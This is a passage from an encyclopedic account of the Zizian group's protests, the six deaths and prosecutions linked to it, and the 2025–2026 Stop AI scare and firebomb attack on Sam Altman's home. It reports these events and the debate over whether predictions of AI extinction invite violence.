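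LaSota and her friends later accused both organisations of discriminating against trans women, misusing donors' money and ignoring animals. The accusation about money was based on a website, since taken down, where a former employee had alleged that people connected with MIRI had committed sexual offences against minors. LaSota became convinced that the allegation was true and that MIRI had used donations to cover it up. Such a payment seemed even worse to her because, under her decision theory, paying off an accuser meant giving in to a threat.

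Read does not endorse the website's accusations, but points to credible reports of sexual misconduct in the wider rationalist scene. CFAR admitted in 2019 that it had mishandled the allegations against Dill, so LaSota was not alone in thinking that the community dealt badly with abuse. None of this shows what MIRI did with its money. On that subject, LaSota was repeating an allegation made by someone who had left MIRI.

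The record on discrimination is mixed. CFAR let Danielson present her techniques in 2017, and the joint committee admitted LaSota in 2018 over Salamon's objections, so the two organisations did not simply shut trans women out, though trans women could still have faced prejudice there. Salamon's published answers deal mainly with LaSota's behaviour and motives. They explain why CFAR stopped inviting her, but LaSota could still have had a genuine complaint even if she held a grudge.

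### The protest of November 2019

CFAR held its alumni reunion that November at a wooded camp in Sonoma County, north of San Francisco. According to SFist (2025), the organisers had barred LaSota and Danielson because they feared violence. Early that morning LaSota emailed members of CFAR and MIRI, urging them to put their hopes back in whatever had first created "these institutions that no longer deserve them".

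Later that day LaSota, Danielson, Borhanian and Leatham, wearing black robes and Guy Fawkes masks, blocked the camp's exits with their vehicles. In their flyers, they accused CFAR of covering up "sex scandals" and mistreating trans women, and complained that MIRI had "missed the rapidly oncoming global catastrophic threat of fascism".

After an emergency call, police wrongly believed that the protesters had guns. A group of children at the camp for a separate event could not leave. The sheriff's office sent a SWAT team, and officers arrested all four protesters. The officers then believed that a fifth protester was loose with a hatchet, but the person was a maintenance worker. Mojave still counts five protesters in the warning.

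Octavia Nouzen, who calls herself a Zizian and says she knew the protesters, told an interviewer that they had planned to peacefully occupy the bridge to the camp and stop people from getting in, and that they did not know about the children. The flyers support her account, since people bring flyers for others to read. But anyone trapped behind masked, robed strangers would have been frightened, whatever the strangers intended. The protesters later accused CFAR's staff of "swatting" them, or making a false report to bring armed police. The mistake about guns does not prove this, because a frightened caller could have made it honestly.

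Bauman and Brown, citing court records, report that each of the four faced a felony conspiracy charge and misdemeanour charges of obstruction and false imprisonment. Dodds reports that the first charges included child endangerment and that prosecutors later reduced all the charges to misdemeanours. The four sued Sonoma County in federal court, alleging that deputies had wrongly arrested them, used excessive force, withheld medication and mocked them for being transgender. The court dismissed the case.

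The group hired Jerold Friedman as their lawyer partly because he was vegan. He saw nothing threatening in them. He remembered "four passionate individuals" who wanted to make the world better, and could not understand "how we got from there to where we are". LaSota's time in custody convinced her that she would "actually never be able to trust society", as she said in court records that the *Chronicle* obtained. She already thought it wrong to surrender, and now she had a personal reason to see the police as an enemy.

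The criminal case lasted more than six years. Danielson pleaded no contest to misdemeanour charges in 2026, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt.

### The name, and the people who reject it

Mojave's warning appeared after the protest and gave the group its name. Mojave called LaSota "a master manipulator" and told readers who worked on AI safety not to join her. The warning may have kept some people away, but it also encouraged outsiders to see the group as a leader with followers. Mojave had counted only about nine people who shared LaSota's ideas and friends.

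Nouzen disputes this account. "There's no organization. There's no centralization," she said, describing a handful of anarchist trans leftists trying to get by. Others close to LaSota say that abuse and mistreatment drove her out of the rationalist community. The *Boston Globe* reported in March 2026 that LaSota rejects the words "Zizian" and "cult".

Some outsiders, including Brennan, also call the group loose, and Dodds, writing in the newsletter iosphere, prefers "disunited". But people who deny having a leader can still defer to one. LaSota held no office, but her theory ranked her above nearly everyone else in moral worth, and people who accepted the theory had reason to accept the ranking. This applies much less to people who only read her blog. The German trader Ophelia Bauckholt, who later died in the Vermont shooting, was a fan of the blog and went to a CFAR event in 2019, but Bauman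 and Brown could not establish that she ever met LaSota.

Danielson gave her account to *Rolling Stone* in April 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) had already reported on an open letter by another associate, Michelle Zajko, although the *Rolling Stone* headline claimed that none of the so-called Zizians had told their side before. Danielson, who had helped to shape the group's ideas and lived with its members for years, said she broke off contact with them in 2022, before the first deaths. A year before she spoke to *Rolling Stone*, her father had also told the *Chronicle* that she had split from the group, and said she was living "completely under the radar". Journalists have not reported any link between her and the later killings.

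### The move to Vallejo

By early 2020 everyone was worn out from living on the boats. Curtis Lind, a former tugboat captain, kept a boat near the *Caleb* in Half Moon Bay and owned a storage yard in Vallejo, north-east of San Francisco. According to Lind, the group proposed living in vans at the yard, where nobody would know they were there. They left the tug to rust.

Lind liked them. He told a documentary maker that he had taken one of them to Walmart to buy her first bra. Pelisek (2025) reports in *Who Are the Zizians?* that just before the pandemic lockdown, a friend asked Lind about the strange new tenants, who walked around naked and wore gas masks. Lind replied, "These are friends of mine." Six to eight people came and went, and Lind later testified that Danielson usually spoke for them.

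The fleet was supposed to let people live cheaply so they could work on AI safety, but Danielson now wrote of wanting a life "independent from the system of rent and social politics". When California suspended evictions during the pandemic, the tenants stopped paying Lind rent. Their refusal fits the principle of never giving in, but they also had mounting legal bills, and many other Californians fell behind on rent that year.

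Relations at the yard stayed civil but awkward throughout the suspension. The Sonoma County case was still open. Around the beginning of 2022, Jerold Friedman stopped hearing from LaSota and Danielson.

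## The Zizians: six deaths and the court cases

In August 2022 Emma Borhanian, one of the four protesters of 2019, reported that LaSota had fallen from a boat in San Francisco Bay. The Coast Guard searched but did not find her, and a newspaper in Fairbanks published an obituary. LaSota was alive, however, and police spoke to her in Vallejo three months later while investigating the attack in which Borhanian died.

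Borhanian was the first of six people to die in events connected with the group.

| Date and place | Who died | Who killed them | Tie to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022, Vallejo, California | Emma Borhanian, 31 | Curtis Lind, during an attack on him | Associate |
| December 2022, Chester Heights, Pennsylvania | Richard Zajko, 72, and Rita Zajko, 69 | Prosecutors accuse their daughter Michelle and others they have not identified | Parents of an associate |
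| 17 January 2025, Vallejo | Curtis Lind, 82 | Prosecutors accuse Maximilian Snyder | Former landlord, and a witness against two associates |
| 20 January 2025, Coventry, Vermont | David Maland, 44 | Prosecutors accuse Teresa Youngblut | None; a Border Patrol agent |
| 20 January 2025, Coventry | Ophelia Bauckholt, 28 | A Border Patrol agent | Associate |

News reports often describe these deaths as six homicides linked to the Zizians. A homicide is any killing of one person by another, including in self-defence, so the six include two associates of the group, Borhanian and Bauckholt, who were shot by people outside it. Prosecutors blame associates for the other four killings. No jury has yet given a verdict on any of the deaths.

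### The attack on Curtis Lind

Lind's dispute with his tenants had become dangerous by 2022. They owed him rent and had allegedly put locks on trailers meant for other people. When he sued for the rent, one of them allegedly pulled a knife on him, and he began to carry a pistol.

Lind, then 80, survived the attack that November but lost the sight in his right eye. He later said that the tenants had asked him to fix a water leak, and that several people attacked him when he arrived. Someone hit him on the head and he lost consciousness. He woke with about 50 puncture wounds, a deep cut across the back of his neck and a samurai sword through his body. He drew the pistol and shot two people, killing Borhanian and wounding Alexander Leatham, another of the 2019 protesters.

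Prosecutors treated Lind's shots as self-defence. They charged Leatham and another tenant, Suri Dao, with attempting to murder Lind and with murdering Borhanian, although Lind had fired the shot that killed her. They argue that people who start a deadly attack are responsible for a death that results when the victim fights back. The murder charge therefore depends on whether Leatham and Dao attacked Lind.

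Lind's injuries leave little doubt that somebody tried to kill him, but they are much weaker evidence of who struck which blow. For that, prosecutors relied heavily on Lind's memory, although he had been unconscious for part of the attack. Police did not seek charges against LaSota. The trial of Leatham and Dao has been postponed repeatedly, partly because one of them was medically unfit to stand trial. It is now due to start in January 2027, more than four years after the attack.

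### Richard and Rita Zajko

Michelle Zajko, who had a master's degree from Temple University and had interned at NASA, started talking to LaSota in 2022. They became close as they grieved for Borhanian.

On 2 January 2023 state police went to check on Zajko's parents at their home in Chester Heights, near Philadelphia, and found both shot dead. Rita Zajko had a wound in the back of her head, and Richard Zajko had wounds in his temple and right hand. Investigators used a neighbour's doorbell recording to date the shootings to New Year's Eve, though some reports give 30 December.

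Police questioned Michelle Zajko that month. They also found LaSota at the hotel where Zajko was staying and arrested LaSota on minor charges of obstructing officers and disorderly conduct. LaSota was released on bail, later failed to appear in court, and became a fugitive.

Almost three and a half years passed before anyone faced a murder charge. On 24 June 2026 the county's chief prosecutor, Tanner Rouse, announced two counts of first-degree murder against Zajko, along with conspiracy and other charges. Keays (2026), in *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*, quotes Rouse as saying that if Zajko did not fire the gun, "she was certainly aligned with those who did." He was "very certain" she had been in the house and had arranged the deaths. He also said that she had not acted alone and that investigators did not know who had helped her.

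Prosecutors allege that Zajko planned the killings and was present, but they have not said who fired. The conspiracy charge requires at least one other person, but Rouse announced no evidence that this was LaSota or anyone else in her circle. Zajko had already denied the killings in a long letter to the media in April 2025, writing, "I didn't murder my parents."

### Lind's death and the letter to Yudkowsky

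Lind was expected to be an important witness at the trial of Leatham and Dao. On 17 January 2025 someone stabbed him and cut his throat outside his gated property in Vallejo. Prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder, a 22-year-old data scientist, with murder and allege that he killed Lind to stop him from testifying.

If the motive was to silence Lind, killing him did not end the case. He had already testified about his tenants, and courts can sometimes admit the earlier testimony of a witness who has died, though a killer might not have known this. The alleged motive alone does not show that Leatham, Dao or LaSota wanted Lind dead or knew that anyone meant to kill him. Leatham and Dao had the most to gain from his silence, and Snyder was not a defendant, but someone can act to help a friend, or a stranger he admires, without being asked.

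The murder case against Snyder has received much less coverage than the one in Vermont, and news outlets have not reported a verdict. In July 2026, a defence lawyer in Vermont still listed California among the states where Zizian cases were pending.

Snyder dictated a letter to reporters from jail, addressed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, saying that he had once been Yudkowsky's follower but no longer was. Yudkowsky refused to read it, saying, "Audience should not be a reward for crime." He had taken the same position on blackmail in the dispute over Roko's basilisk. The letter is good evidence that Snyder knew Yudkowsky's work and had turned against him, but it does not help establish who killed Lind.

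### The shooting in Vermont

Three days after Lind's death, a Border Patrol agent and one of LaSota's readers died beside a highway on the other side of the country.

Teresa Youngblut, a 21-year-old from Seattle, was travelling with Ophelia Bauckholt, the German trader who had admired LaSota's blog. On 14 January a worker at their hotel in Lyndonville, Vermont, reported that the pair wore black tactical-style clothing and that one of them seemed to be carrying a gun. When Homeland Security agents and state police questioned them, they said they were in Vermont to buy property. They then moved to a hotel in Newport, 35 miles north. According to Youngblut's lawyer, Steven Barth, in the following days officers tailed their car, watched their hotel and started conversations with them while posing as local civilians.

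On 20 January agents watched Bauckholt wrap objects in aluminium foil in a Walmart car park. Searchers later found foil-wrapped phones in the car, apparently wrapped to prevent tracking. Youngblut drove away with Bauckholt in the passenger seat, and Maland pulled the car over on Interstate 91.

The two sides describe the stop differently. According to the Justice Department's *Seattle Woman Indicted for Murder of U.S. Border Patrol Agent in Vermont*, Youngblut got out of the car and opened fire without warning. Jamie Loomis, an investigator with the federal firearms agency, says that Youngblut pointed a pistol at Maland and fired, that a second agent shot and wounded Youngblut, and that the same agent then saw Bauckholt trying to draw a gun and shot her too. Bauckholt died at the scene. Maland died from a single neck wound about half an hour after the shooting.

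Donoghue reports in *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* that Youngblut was holding a .40-calibre Glock and that investigators found two .40-calibre cartridge cases at the scene. This supports the claim that Youngblut fired twice, though it does not show who fired first. Donoghue also reports that Bauckholt's pistol was in a holster at her waist. This is consistent with her having started to draw it, but also with her never having reached for it, so the official claim that she tried to draw depends mainly on the account of the agent who shot her.

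Barth's account starts earlier. In his July 2026 filing, he wrote that one federal agent told Maland to make a "pretextual traffic stop" as soon as the car left the car park. In such a stop, officers use a minor violation to pull over someone they suspect of something more serious. Documents written afterwards gave immigration concerns as the reason for the stop, but Barth says officers had already checked Bauckholt's status and found her visa valid (Keays 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). By Barth's account, the agents waited more than half an hour, then decided to remove the pair by force and detain them on suspicion of "alien smuggling".

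American courts generally allow pretextual stops if the violation is real. If the agents knew their stated reason was false, the defence could challenge both the stop and their honesty as witnesses. That would not prove Youngblut didn't shoot Maland. Barth is much less specific about the shooting, writing that after the pair were ordered out of the car "shots were fired, including by at least one Border Patrol Agent," which leaves open who fired first.

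Inside the car, investigators found a ballistic helmet, a night-vision device, two full-face respirators, two-way radios, ammunition and some used shooting-range targets. They also took about a dozen electronic devices and Youngblut's journal. The equipment suggests that the pair were preparing for danger, but it does not show whether they planned an attack or feared one. The journal and devices may contain clearer evidence of their intentions.

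### The capital case against Youngblut

Prosecutors first charged Youngblut with assault and firearms offences that did not carry the death penalty. The Trump administration, which wanted more federal executions, signalled early on that more serious charges would follow. Youngblut's lawyers asked for time until the end of January 2026 to gather reasons why prosecutors should not seek the death penalty, but Judge Christina Reiss refused to delay the decision, according to Newsday.

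On 14 August 2025 a grand jury returned a new indictment against Youngblut with four counts: the murder of Maland, an armed assault on two other agents, and two related firearms offences. The attorney general, Pamela Bondi, directed prosecutors to seek the death penalty. Vermont abolished its death penalty in 1972, but that does not prevent a death sentence in a federal case like this one. The Associated Press' *Zizians group member pleads not guilty to murder and other charges* (2025) reports that Youngblut denied all the charges at a hearing on 5 September.

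The case then slowed. The first deadline for pretrial motions, in November 2025, was soon postponed. VTDigger (2026), a Vermont news site, reported that prosecutors and defence lawyers jointly asked for more time in February 2026, the day before the new deadline, telling the court that "substantial work" remained.

By July the two sides were openly arguing. Barth said he had waited 18 months for the government's evidence and had received little of it. He asked Reiss to order full copies of every phone that officers had used during the surveillance, the stop and its aftermath, including personal phones. He argued that officers might delete messages on purpose or lose them when they cleared or replaced a phone. He also thought prosecutors should not leave the task to the officers, because they had shot two people, some had hired lawyers immediately, and they might not want unfavourable evidence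 to survive.

The only item known to be gone is an agent's uniform. The prosecutor Matthew Lasher had told Barth in February 2025 that he had authorised its disposal because it was soaked in blood after the agent gave Maland first aid, and that the agent's weapon and equipment were safe. The phones probably matter more, because messages sent during the six days of surveillance could show what the officers suspected, who ordered the stop and whether they believed the immigration explanation. The dispute over the phones was still going on at the end of the month, according to *Dispute over evidence preservation heats up in border agent’s killing* (Keays, 2026).

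In a separate dispute, Youngblut's lawyers complained of "failures" in the system for screening Youngblut's records and asked for a new one. Reiss denied the request, as Keays reported in *Judge denies Youngblut's bid to change record screening* (2026). Reiss had already agreed at the plea hearing that medical and mental health records were privileged, and said the government would have to ask her permission before requesting any.

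On 28 September 2026 Reiss held the first hearing in more than a year. She told the lawyers that she was "not willing to leave the discovery process unsupervised", referring to the stage in which the prosecution shares its evidence with the defence. She also asked them to agree on a timetable for pretrial motions, saying, "If you can't do it, I'll do it" (Keays, 2026). She scheduled the next hearing for 23 November and planned to hold regular hearings after that.

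### The links between the deaths

Investigators connect the Vermont shooting to the Pennsylvania killings through guns. The federal firearms agency says that Michelle Zajko bought four guns from a Vermont dealer over two days about a year before the shooting, and that two of them were the pistols Youngblut and Bauckholt were carrying in Coventry.

Zajko's federal charge in Vermont is for making false statements to the gun dealer, not for supplying weapons to Youngblut, as some reports say. VTDigger has corrected its description of the case. Prosecutors can prove the charge without proving that she knew what anyone would do with the guns. The purchases suggest that these people shared weapons and perhaps money. Zajko may have known why her friends wanted guns, but a sale a year before the shooting is poor evidence that she expected them to kill a border agent.

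A marriage-licence application connects the Vermont shooting with Lind's death. Snyder and Youngblut, who are accused of killings three days apart, had applied to marry, so they knew each other and may have been close. Ozy Brennan portrays Snyder as someone who had mostly just read LaSota's blog. Snyder may have had little contact with LaSota herself, but he knew at least one person whom the authorities place in her circle. The application does not show what the couple said to each other about Lind.

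The Vermont shooting began with a stop whose time and place the agents chose, which weighs against reading the dates as a sign of coordinated attacks. Officers also observed Youngblut and Bauckholt in Vermont the week of Lind's death, and all four counts against Youngblut concern the Coventry shooting.

Federal prosecutors suspect some cooperation. At the plea hearing in September 2025, Dennis Robinson told the court that the investigation was continuing and spoke of people who had worked together, according to VTDigger (2025). Rouse alleges a conspiracy in Pennsylvania. But no prosecutor has charged anyone with a plan that covers more than one of the attacks, or with ordering a killing on LaSota's behalf. The known links are consistent with a central figure directing the violence, but also with a few friends, who shared guns and a deep distrust of the state, getting into separate conflicts.

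### LaSota's arrest and the Maryland cases

No prosecutor has charged LaSota with any of the six killings. The Washington Examiner's *Attorney for ‘Zizian’ ringleader accuses DOJ of misgendering client* reported this when discussing her federal case, and it remained true after the June 2026 charges against Zajko.

Police arrested LaSota, Zajko and their associate Daniel Blank in February 2025, after a landowner in Frostburg, western Maryland, found them living in box trucks on his property. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* describes the state case that followed, over trespassing, guns and drugs. The case began with misdemeanour trespassing, but by July 2025 LaSota faced 12 state charges, Blank 15 and Zajko 17, with possible sentences ranging from three months to 20 years each (VTDigger, 2025).

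The three wanted a joint trial. In January 2026 a judge allowed them to prepare their defence together, which is unusual for prisoners whose interests may conflict. On the way into court, LaSota accused prosecutors of pressing them to take plea deals that would involve perjury. Later that month Zajko said she wanted to dismiss her public defender and represent herself, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Zizian’ suspect to represent self at trial* (2026).

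LaSota also faces a federal charge of having guns or ammunition while a fugitive, which carries a maximum sentence of 15 years. Prosecutors have to prove that she had the weapons and knew she was a fugitive, but do not have to connect her to any death. When she first appeared in federal court in Baltimore, she refused to stand, pleaded not guilty and called the government's case part of a "genocide" against transgender people, The Banner reported.

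Her lawyers moved to dismiss the gun count. Judge James Bredar ruled on the motion on 5 March 2026, and the prosecution continued. *The Zizians and the Second Amendment* (2026), on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes his decision. He was due to hear arguments the following week about whether to exclude the evidence from Frostburg. The evening before that hearing, her lawyer Gary Proctor instead asked for an examination of whether she was mentally fit to stand trial.

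Proctor told the court that LaSota could not follow the proceedings. He said she equated being a fugitive with being transgender and had accused a judge of belonging to an organised crime ring, according to CP24 (2026). LaSota objected that Proctor had a conflict of interest and asked to represent herself. Bredar ordered the examination and moved her into federal custody for it.

LaSota's remarks could be symptoms of illness, as Proctor believed, but they could also reflect extreme political beliefs, since she had been writing for years that corrupt people had taken over the state. The legal test concerns whether a defendant understands what a judge and a jury do and can help with a defence. A defendant can pass it while believing that the whole trial is illegitimate.

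In November 2026, LaSota won her request to represent herself in the federal case (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*). A court can allow this only if the defendant is competent to stand trial, so Bredar had presumably decided that she was. She will have to question the witnesses to her arrest and argue for her acquittal herself.

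## The Stop AI scare of 2025 and the attack on Sam Altman's home in 2026

In November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to shelter in place because of an alleged threat by Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI. Five months later, someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home. Daniel Moreno-Gama, the 20-year-old Texan charged with attempted murder over the attack, had posted on the online forums of Stop AI and of an older group, PauseAI. By contrast, none of the six deaths connected with the Zizians came from an attack on an AI company.

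### PauseAI and Stop AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most advanced AI systems. The letter inspired the name of PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht two months later. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes how PauseAI grew from a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels into an international movement with local chapters. The institute is now PauseAI's largest funder. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist, runs a separate organisation, PauseAI US, from Berkeley. Her earlier work at a think tank was on the welfare of wild animals, a cause that few people outside effective altruism take up.

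PauseAI's volunteers carry placards, sign petitions and meet politicians. PauseAI forbids them to break the law. It counts property damage as violence, and it also rules out milder tactics such as chaining oneself to a door or blocking a gate.

Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in PauseAI, thought this was not enough. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. In 2024 they launched Stop AI, which took its tactics from *The Methods of Nonviolent Action*, a 1973 book by the political scientist Gene Sharp whose methods include sit-ins, obstruction and deliberately going to prison. Stop AI's members blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's. In November 2025 a member of the group's legal defence team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre.

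Both groups share the fear of superintelligence that spread through LessWrong, but they differ from most rationalists and effective altruists over what to do about it. Effective altruists who worry about AI have mostly gone into research, policy and grant-making, and some work at the companies the protesters picket. Yudkowsky wants a worldwide halt, as PauseAI does, but he has spent most of his career trying to persuade people through long arguments. A protest movement needs large numbers of people, including many who would never read the Sequences. Matthew Hall, who became Stop AI's leader in October 2025, hoped to help organise a global general strike before AI took so many jobs that a strike would no longer put pressure on anyone.

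### The alarm over Sam Kirchner

Kirchner, 27, had often advocated nonviolence in public. Friends believed he meant it, but they also found him hot-headed and thought his belief that AI would soon kill everyone was making him suffer. He often talked about the danger to his sister. Hall wanted Stop AI to sound more hopeful, and thought Kirchner felt betrayed by this.

According to Hall and another organiser, Wynd Kaufmyn, the crisis began on Sunday 16 November with a quarrel over the wording of publicity for a demonstration. Kirchner walked out of the meeting. Hall says Kirchner came to him that evening, demanded access to the group's money, and punched him several times in the head when he refused. Kaufmyn did not see this, but she went with Hall to the hospital, where staff examined him for concussion. Hall says Kirchner apologised the next morning but said he had given up on nonviolence.

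Members called the police, and nothing came of it. Stop AI then expelled Kirchner. When he failed to appear in court over an earlier arrest for blocking OpenAI's doors, members went to his flat in West Oakland and found it unlocked and empty. They called the police again and warned AI companies that he might be dangerous. Just before 4 a.m. on Friday 21 November, Kirchner posted on X that he was no longer part of Stop AI. Later that day OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Goldman reports that callers had told police he was threatening to go to several of the offices to "murder people".

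No attack followed. Kirchner had taken his bicycle and left his phone and laptop behind, and two of his friends guessed that he was camping somewhere. Goldman reported in April 2026 that he was still missing. In July, Kahan (2026) wrote on the Israeli news site ynet that the disappearance of a leading activist, presumably Kirchner, was a mystery that had raised fears that the movement might turn violent.

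Kirchner's disappearance is poor evidence that he planned violence, since a frightened or ashamed man might also leave home without his phone. Reporters could not reach him, so the account of that week comes almost entirely from people who had just fallen out with him. They had reasons to protect the group's reputation, but that was probably not their only motive, because the group told the companies it was protesting against that its own founder might hurt someone.

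Stop AI has since said that it removed both its founders in 2025. Its members still break the law to protest. Reichstadter went to jail in December 2025 for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises, and Kaufmyn was in jail by August 2026 for locking the company's doors. International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) calls her the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest, although Reichstadter had already spent time in custody.

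### The firebomb

*Criminal Complaint*, by the FBI agent Villalobos (2026), gives the federal government's account of the attack on Altman's home. At about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, Moreno-Gama allegedly threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns in San Francisco. The bottle started a fire on top of a driveway gate, and he fled. At about 5 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and struck the glass doors with a chair. Security staff say he told them he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with incendiary devices, a lighter and a jug of kerosene. Nobody was hurt at either place.

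He was also carrying a three-part document. The first part, headed "Your Last Warning", named him as its author, said that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and addresses of what appeared to be AI executives, board members and investors. He wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, "then I must lead by example". The second part was about the risk AI poses to humanity. The third was a letter to Altman in case he survived, telling him to take his survival as "a sign from the divine to redeem yourself". Villalobos adds that Moreno-Gama appears to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college in Texas on the day of the attack.

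Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. The "firearm" in the complaint is a "destructive device," a category that includes firebombs and that federal law counts as a firearm. Police later learned of a gun when a housekeeper found one in a hotel room registered to him.

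California charged him with eight further offences, including two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at the house (Rodriguez, Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026, *‘If I am going to advocate for others to kill and commit’*). The state charges carry a sentence of 19 years to life.

### Warnings on two forums

Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public Discord chat server about two years earlier. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) reports that he posted 34 messages there. He attended no events and had no role in the group. Its moderators found no explicit call for violence in his messages but warned him about one they considered ambiguous. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator started deleting his messages, as is usual with a ban, but stopped when the group realised that investigators might need them.

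The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) reports that a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. The warning appears to have been a response to his message of 3 December 2025, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He used the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

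He also posted on Stop AI's forum. According to the group, he introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone answered with a firm yes, and he never posted there again.

Six long posts appeared on a Substack newsletter in his name between January and March 2026. One, "A Eulogy for Man", argues that when a more advanced human civilisation meets a weaker one, the result is often conquest and genocide, so building a more advanced machine is madness. It blames "a few insecure men at the top". It praises the martyr, who dies for ideas, and the warrior, who is also willing to kill for them, and asks readers to follow the spirit of both. The essay names no target and describes no plan, but after the attack it is hard to read the passage about the warrior as only rhetoric.

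### Illness and intent

Diamond Ward, the public defender in the state case, says that Moreno-Gama is autistic and was in an acute mental health crisis. He pleaded not guilty on 5 May 2026. Outside court that day, Ward described him as a kind young man who had been publicly advocating "peaceful measures" against the danger of AI, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. His parents said he had never harmed anyone and had only recently begun to have mental health problems.

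A week later Ward asked Judge Kenneth Wine to release him. She said he had been attending community college and working at a pizzeria, had no criminal record, had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had received more than one diagnosis. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home will remain* also reports the response of the prosecutor, Heather Trevisan, who said he had spent weeks planning to rent a car, get a gun and ammunition, drive from Texas and buy kerosene. She complained that the defence had blacked out most of the doctor's report it handed over.

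Wine kept Moreno-Gama in custody. He accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously ill, but said he had to protect the public from someone who would throw a firebomb at a house, "no matter how incompetently".

San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, had gone further than Wine and said there was no evidence of mental illness at all. Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home appears in* quotes her as saying that the accused "understood what he believed his mission to be". Her claim about the evidence is difficult to maintain now. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026) reports that at a hearing on 8 July the court heard he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which suspends a prosecution while the defendant receives treatment. Ward said the accused had been suffering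 from acute psychosis and was now being treated. The defence had earlier sought diversion but was not pursuing it for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing, which tests whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial, for 19 August.

A person can plan carefully in pursuit of a delusion, so weeks of preparation do not rule out psychosis. A person with a diagnosis can also intend to kill. If he wrote the document police found on him, its first part is strong evidence of intent. The prosecution needs that evidence because the fire did little more than burn a gate, and by early May officials had still not said whether Altman was at home.

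### The gunfire two days later

Early on 12 April, police responded to reports of possible shots near the same house. They arrested two people in their twenties and seized three guns from a residence. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire, days after Molotov cocktail* (2026) reported, citing police, that shots had hit Altman's home. But the next day, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News that the incident had nothing to do with Altman and that there was no sign anyone had targeted the house.

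The pair faced a charge of negligent discharge, which means firing a gun carelessly and does not require a target. Nobody has reported a motive or any connection to Moreno-Gama or the debate about AI, so the incident does not belong on lists of attacks on AI executives.

### How close the two men were to the community

Unlike the Zizians, neither man came out of a closed household with its own doctrine. Stop AI has a little in common with such offshoots, because people who met through PauseAI founded it after rejecting PauseAI's cautious tactics. But they kept much the same view of AI, and the group has a public forum, elected a leader who disagreed with one of the founders, and expelled that founder when he allegedly turned violent.

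Kirchner's tie to the rationalists seems to have been indirect. He took up an idea they had done the most to spread, but the people who knew him describe him as a protester and don't mention rationalist workshops or group houses. Unlike someone who only reads about AI risk, he spent his days with colleagues who shared his fear. They could have made it worse by talking about extinction all the time, but they also noticed when he changed.

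Reporters and campaigners usually describe Moreno-Gama as a lone man who had posted on forums. The 34 messages support this, although the figure comes from PauseAI, which has an obvious interest in distancing itself from him. PauseAI US had little chance to know him well either. Elmore told Goldman that Moreno-Gama had never got further than the public server, which is separate from the channels her organisation uses.

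Police have looked into whether he had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a young woman police had not identified phoned his hotel on 8 April to request a late checkout for him. He spent that night in Redding, in the far north of California, for reasons the authorities have not explained, and returned to the same hotel the next day. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy. If she did help him, he was not acting alone, but he would be part of an offshoot only if she or others turned out to belong to one.

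It is less clear that he read the rationalists. His alias comes from science fiction, and his argument about advanced civilisations is so familiar that he could have met it almost anywhere. The published extracts from his essay contain no probabilities and none of the usual rationalist vocabulary. He could have learned to fear extinction from PauseAI, the news or the heads of AI companies. By contrast, investigators and journalists can trace particular Zizian beliefs to particular blog posts.

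### Do predictions of extinction invite violence?

Within two days of the attack, Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite." Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, has made the case at more length. She argues that young, anxious people looking for a purpose can become radicalised simply by hearing that everyone is about to die, though she does not accuse the campaigners of calling for violence. As an example, she pointed Goldman to a 2024 documentary, *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, in which Elmore holds a sign saying that humanity cannot survive AI smarter than itself. Weiss-Blatt thinks the lockdown at OpenAI in November 2025 was a clear warning.

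If someone believes a company is about to kill eight billion people, killing its chief executive can look like self-defence on behalf of everyone else. Weiss-Blatt fears this reasoning, and the best evidence for her view is the document that prosecutors cite, which seems to follow it by discussing the attack in the first part and human extinction in the second. Ward's account does not contradict hers, because an illness could explain why the attacker acted when many others with the same fear have not, while the fear explains why he chose Altman.

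Campaigners reply that the fear, even if justified, does not justify violence. Yudkowsky proposes a halt enforced by states. Attacks by individuals could not achieve one, because stopping a single company would give its competitors no reason to slow down. If Altman had been killed, OpenAI would still have had its engineers, computers and money. His death would also have made governments less willing to listen to the people asking for a treaty. Krishnan's post suggests that this can happen quickly, even when nobody is hurt.

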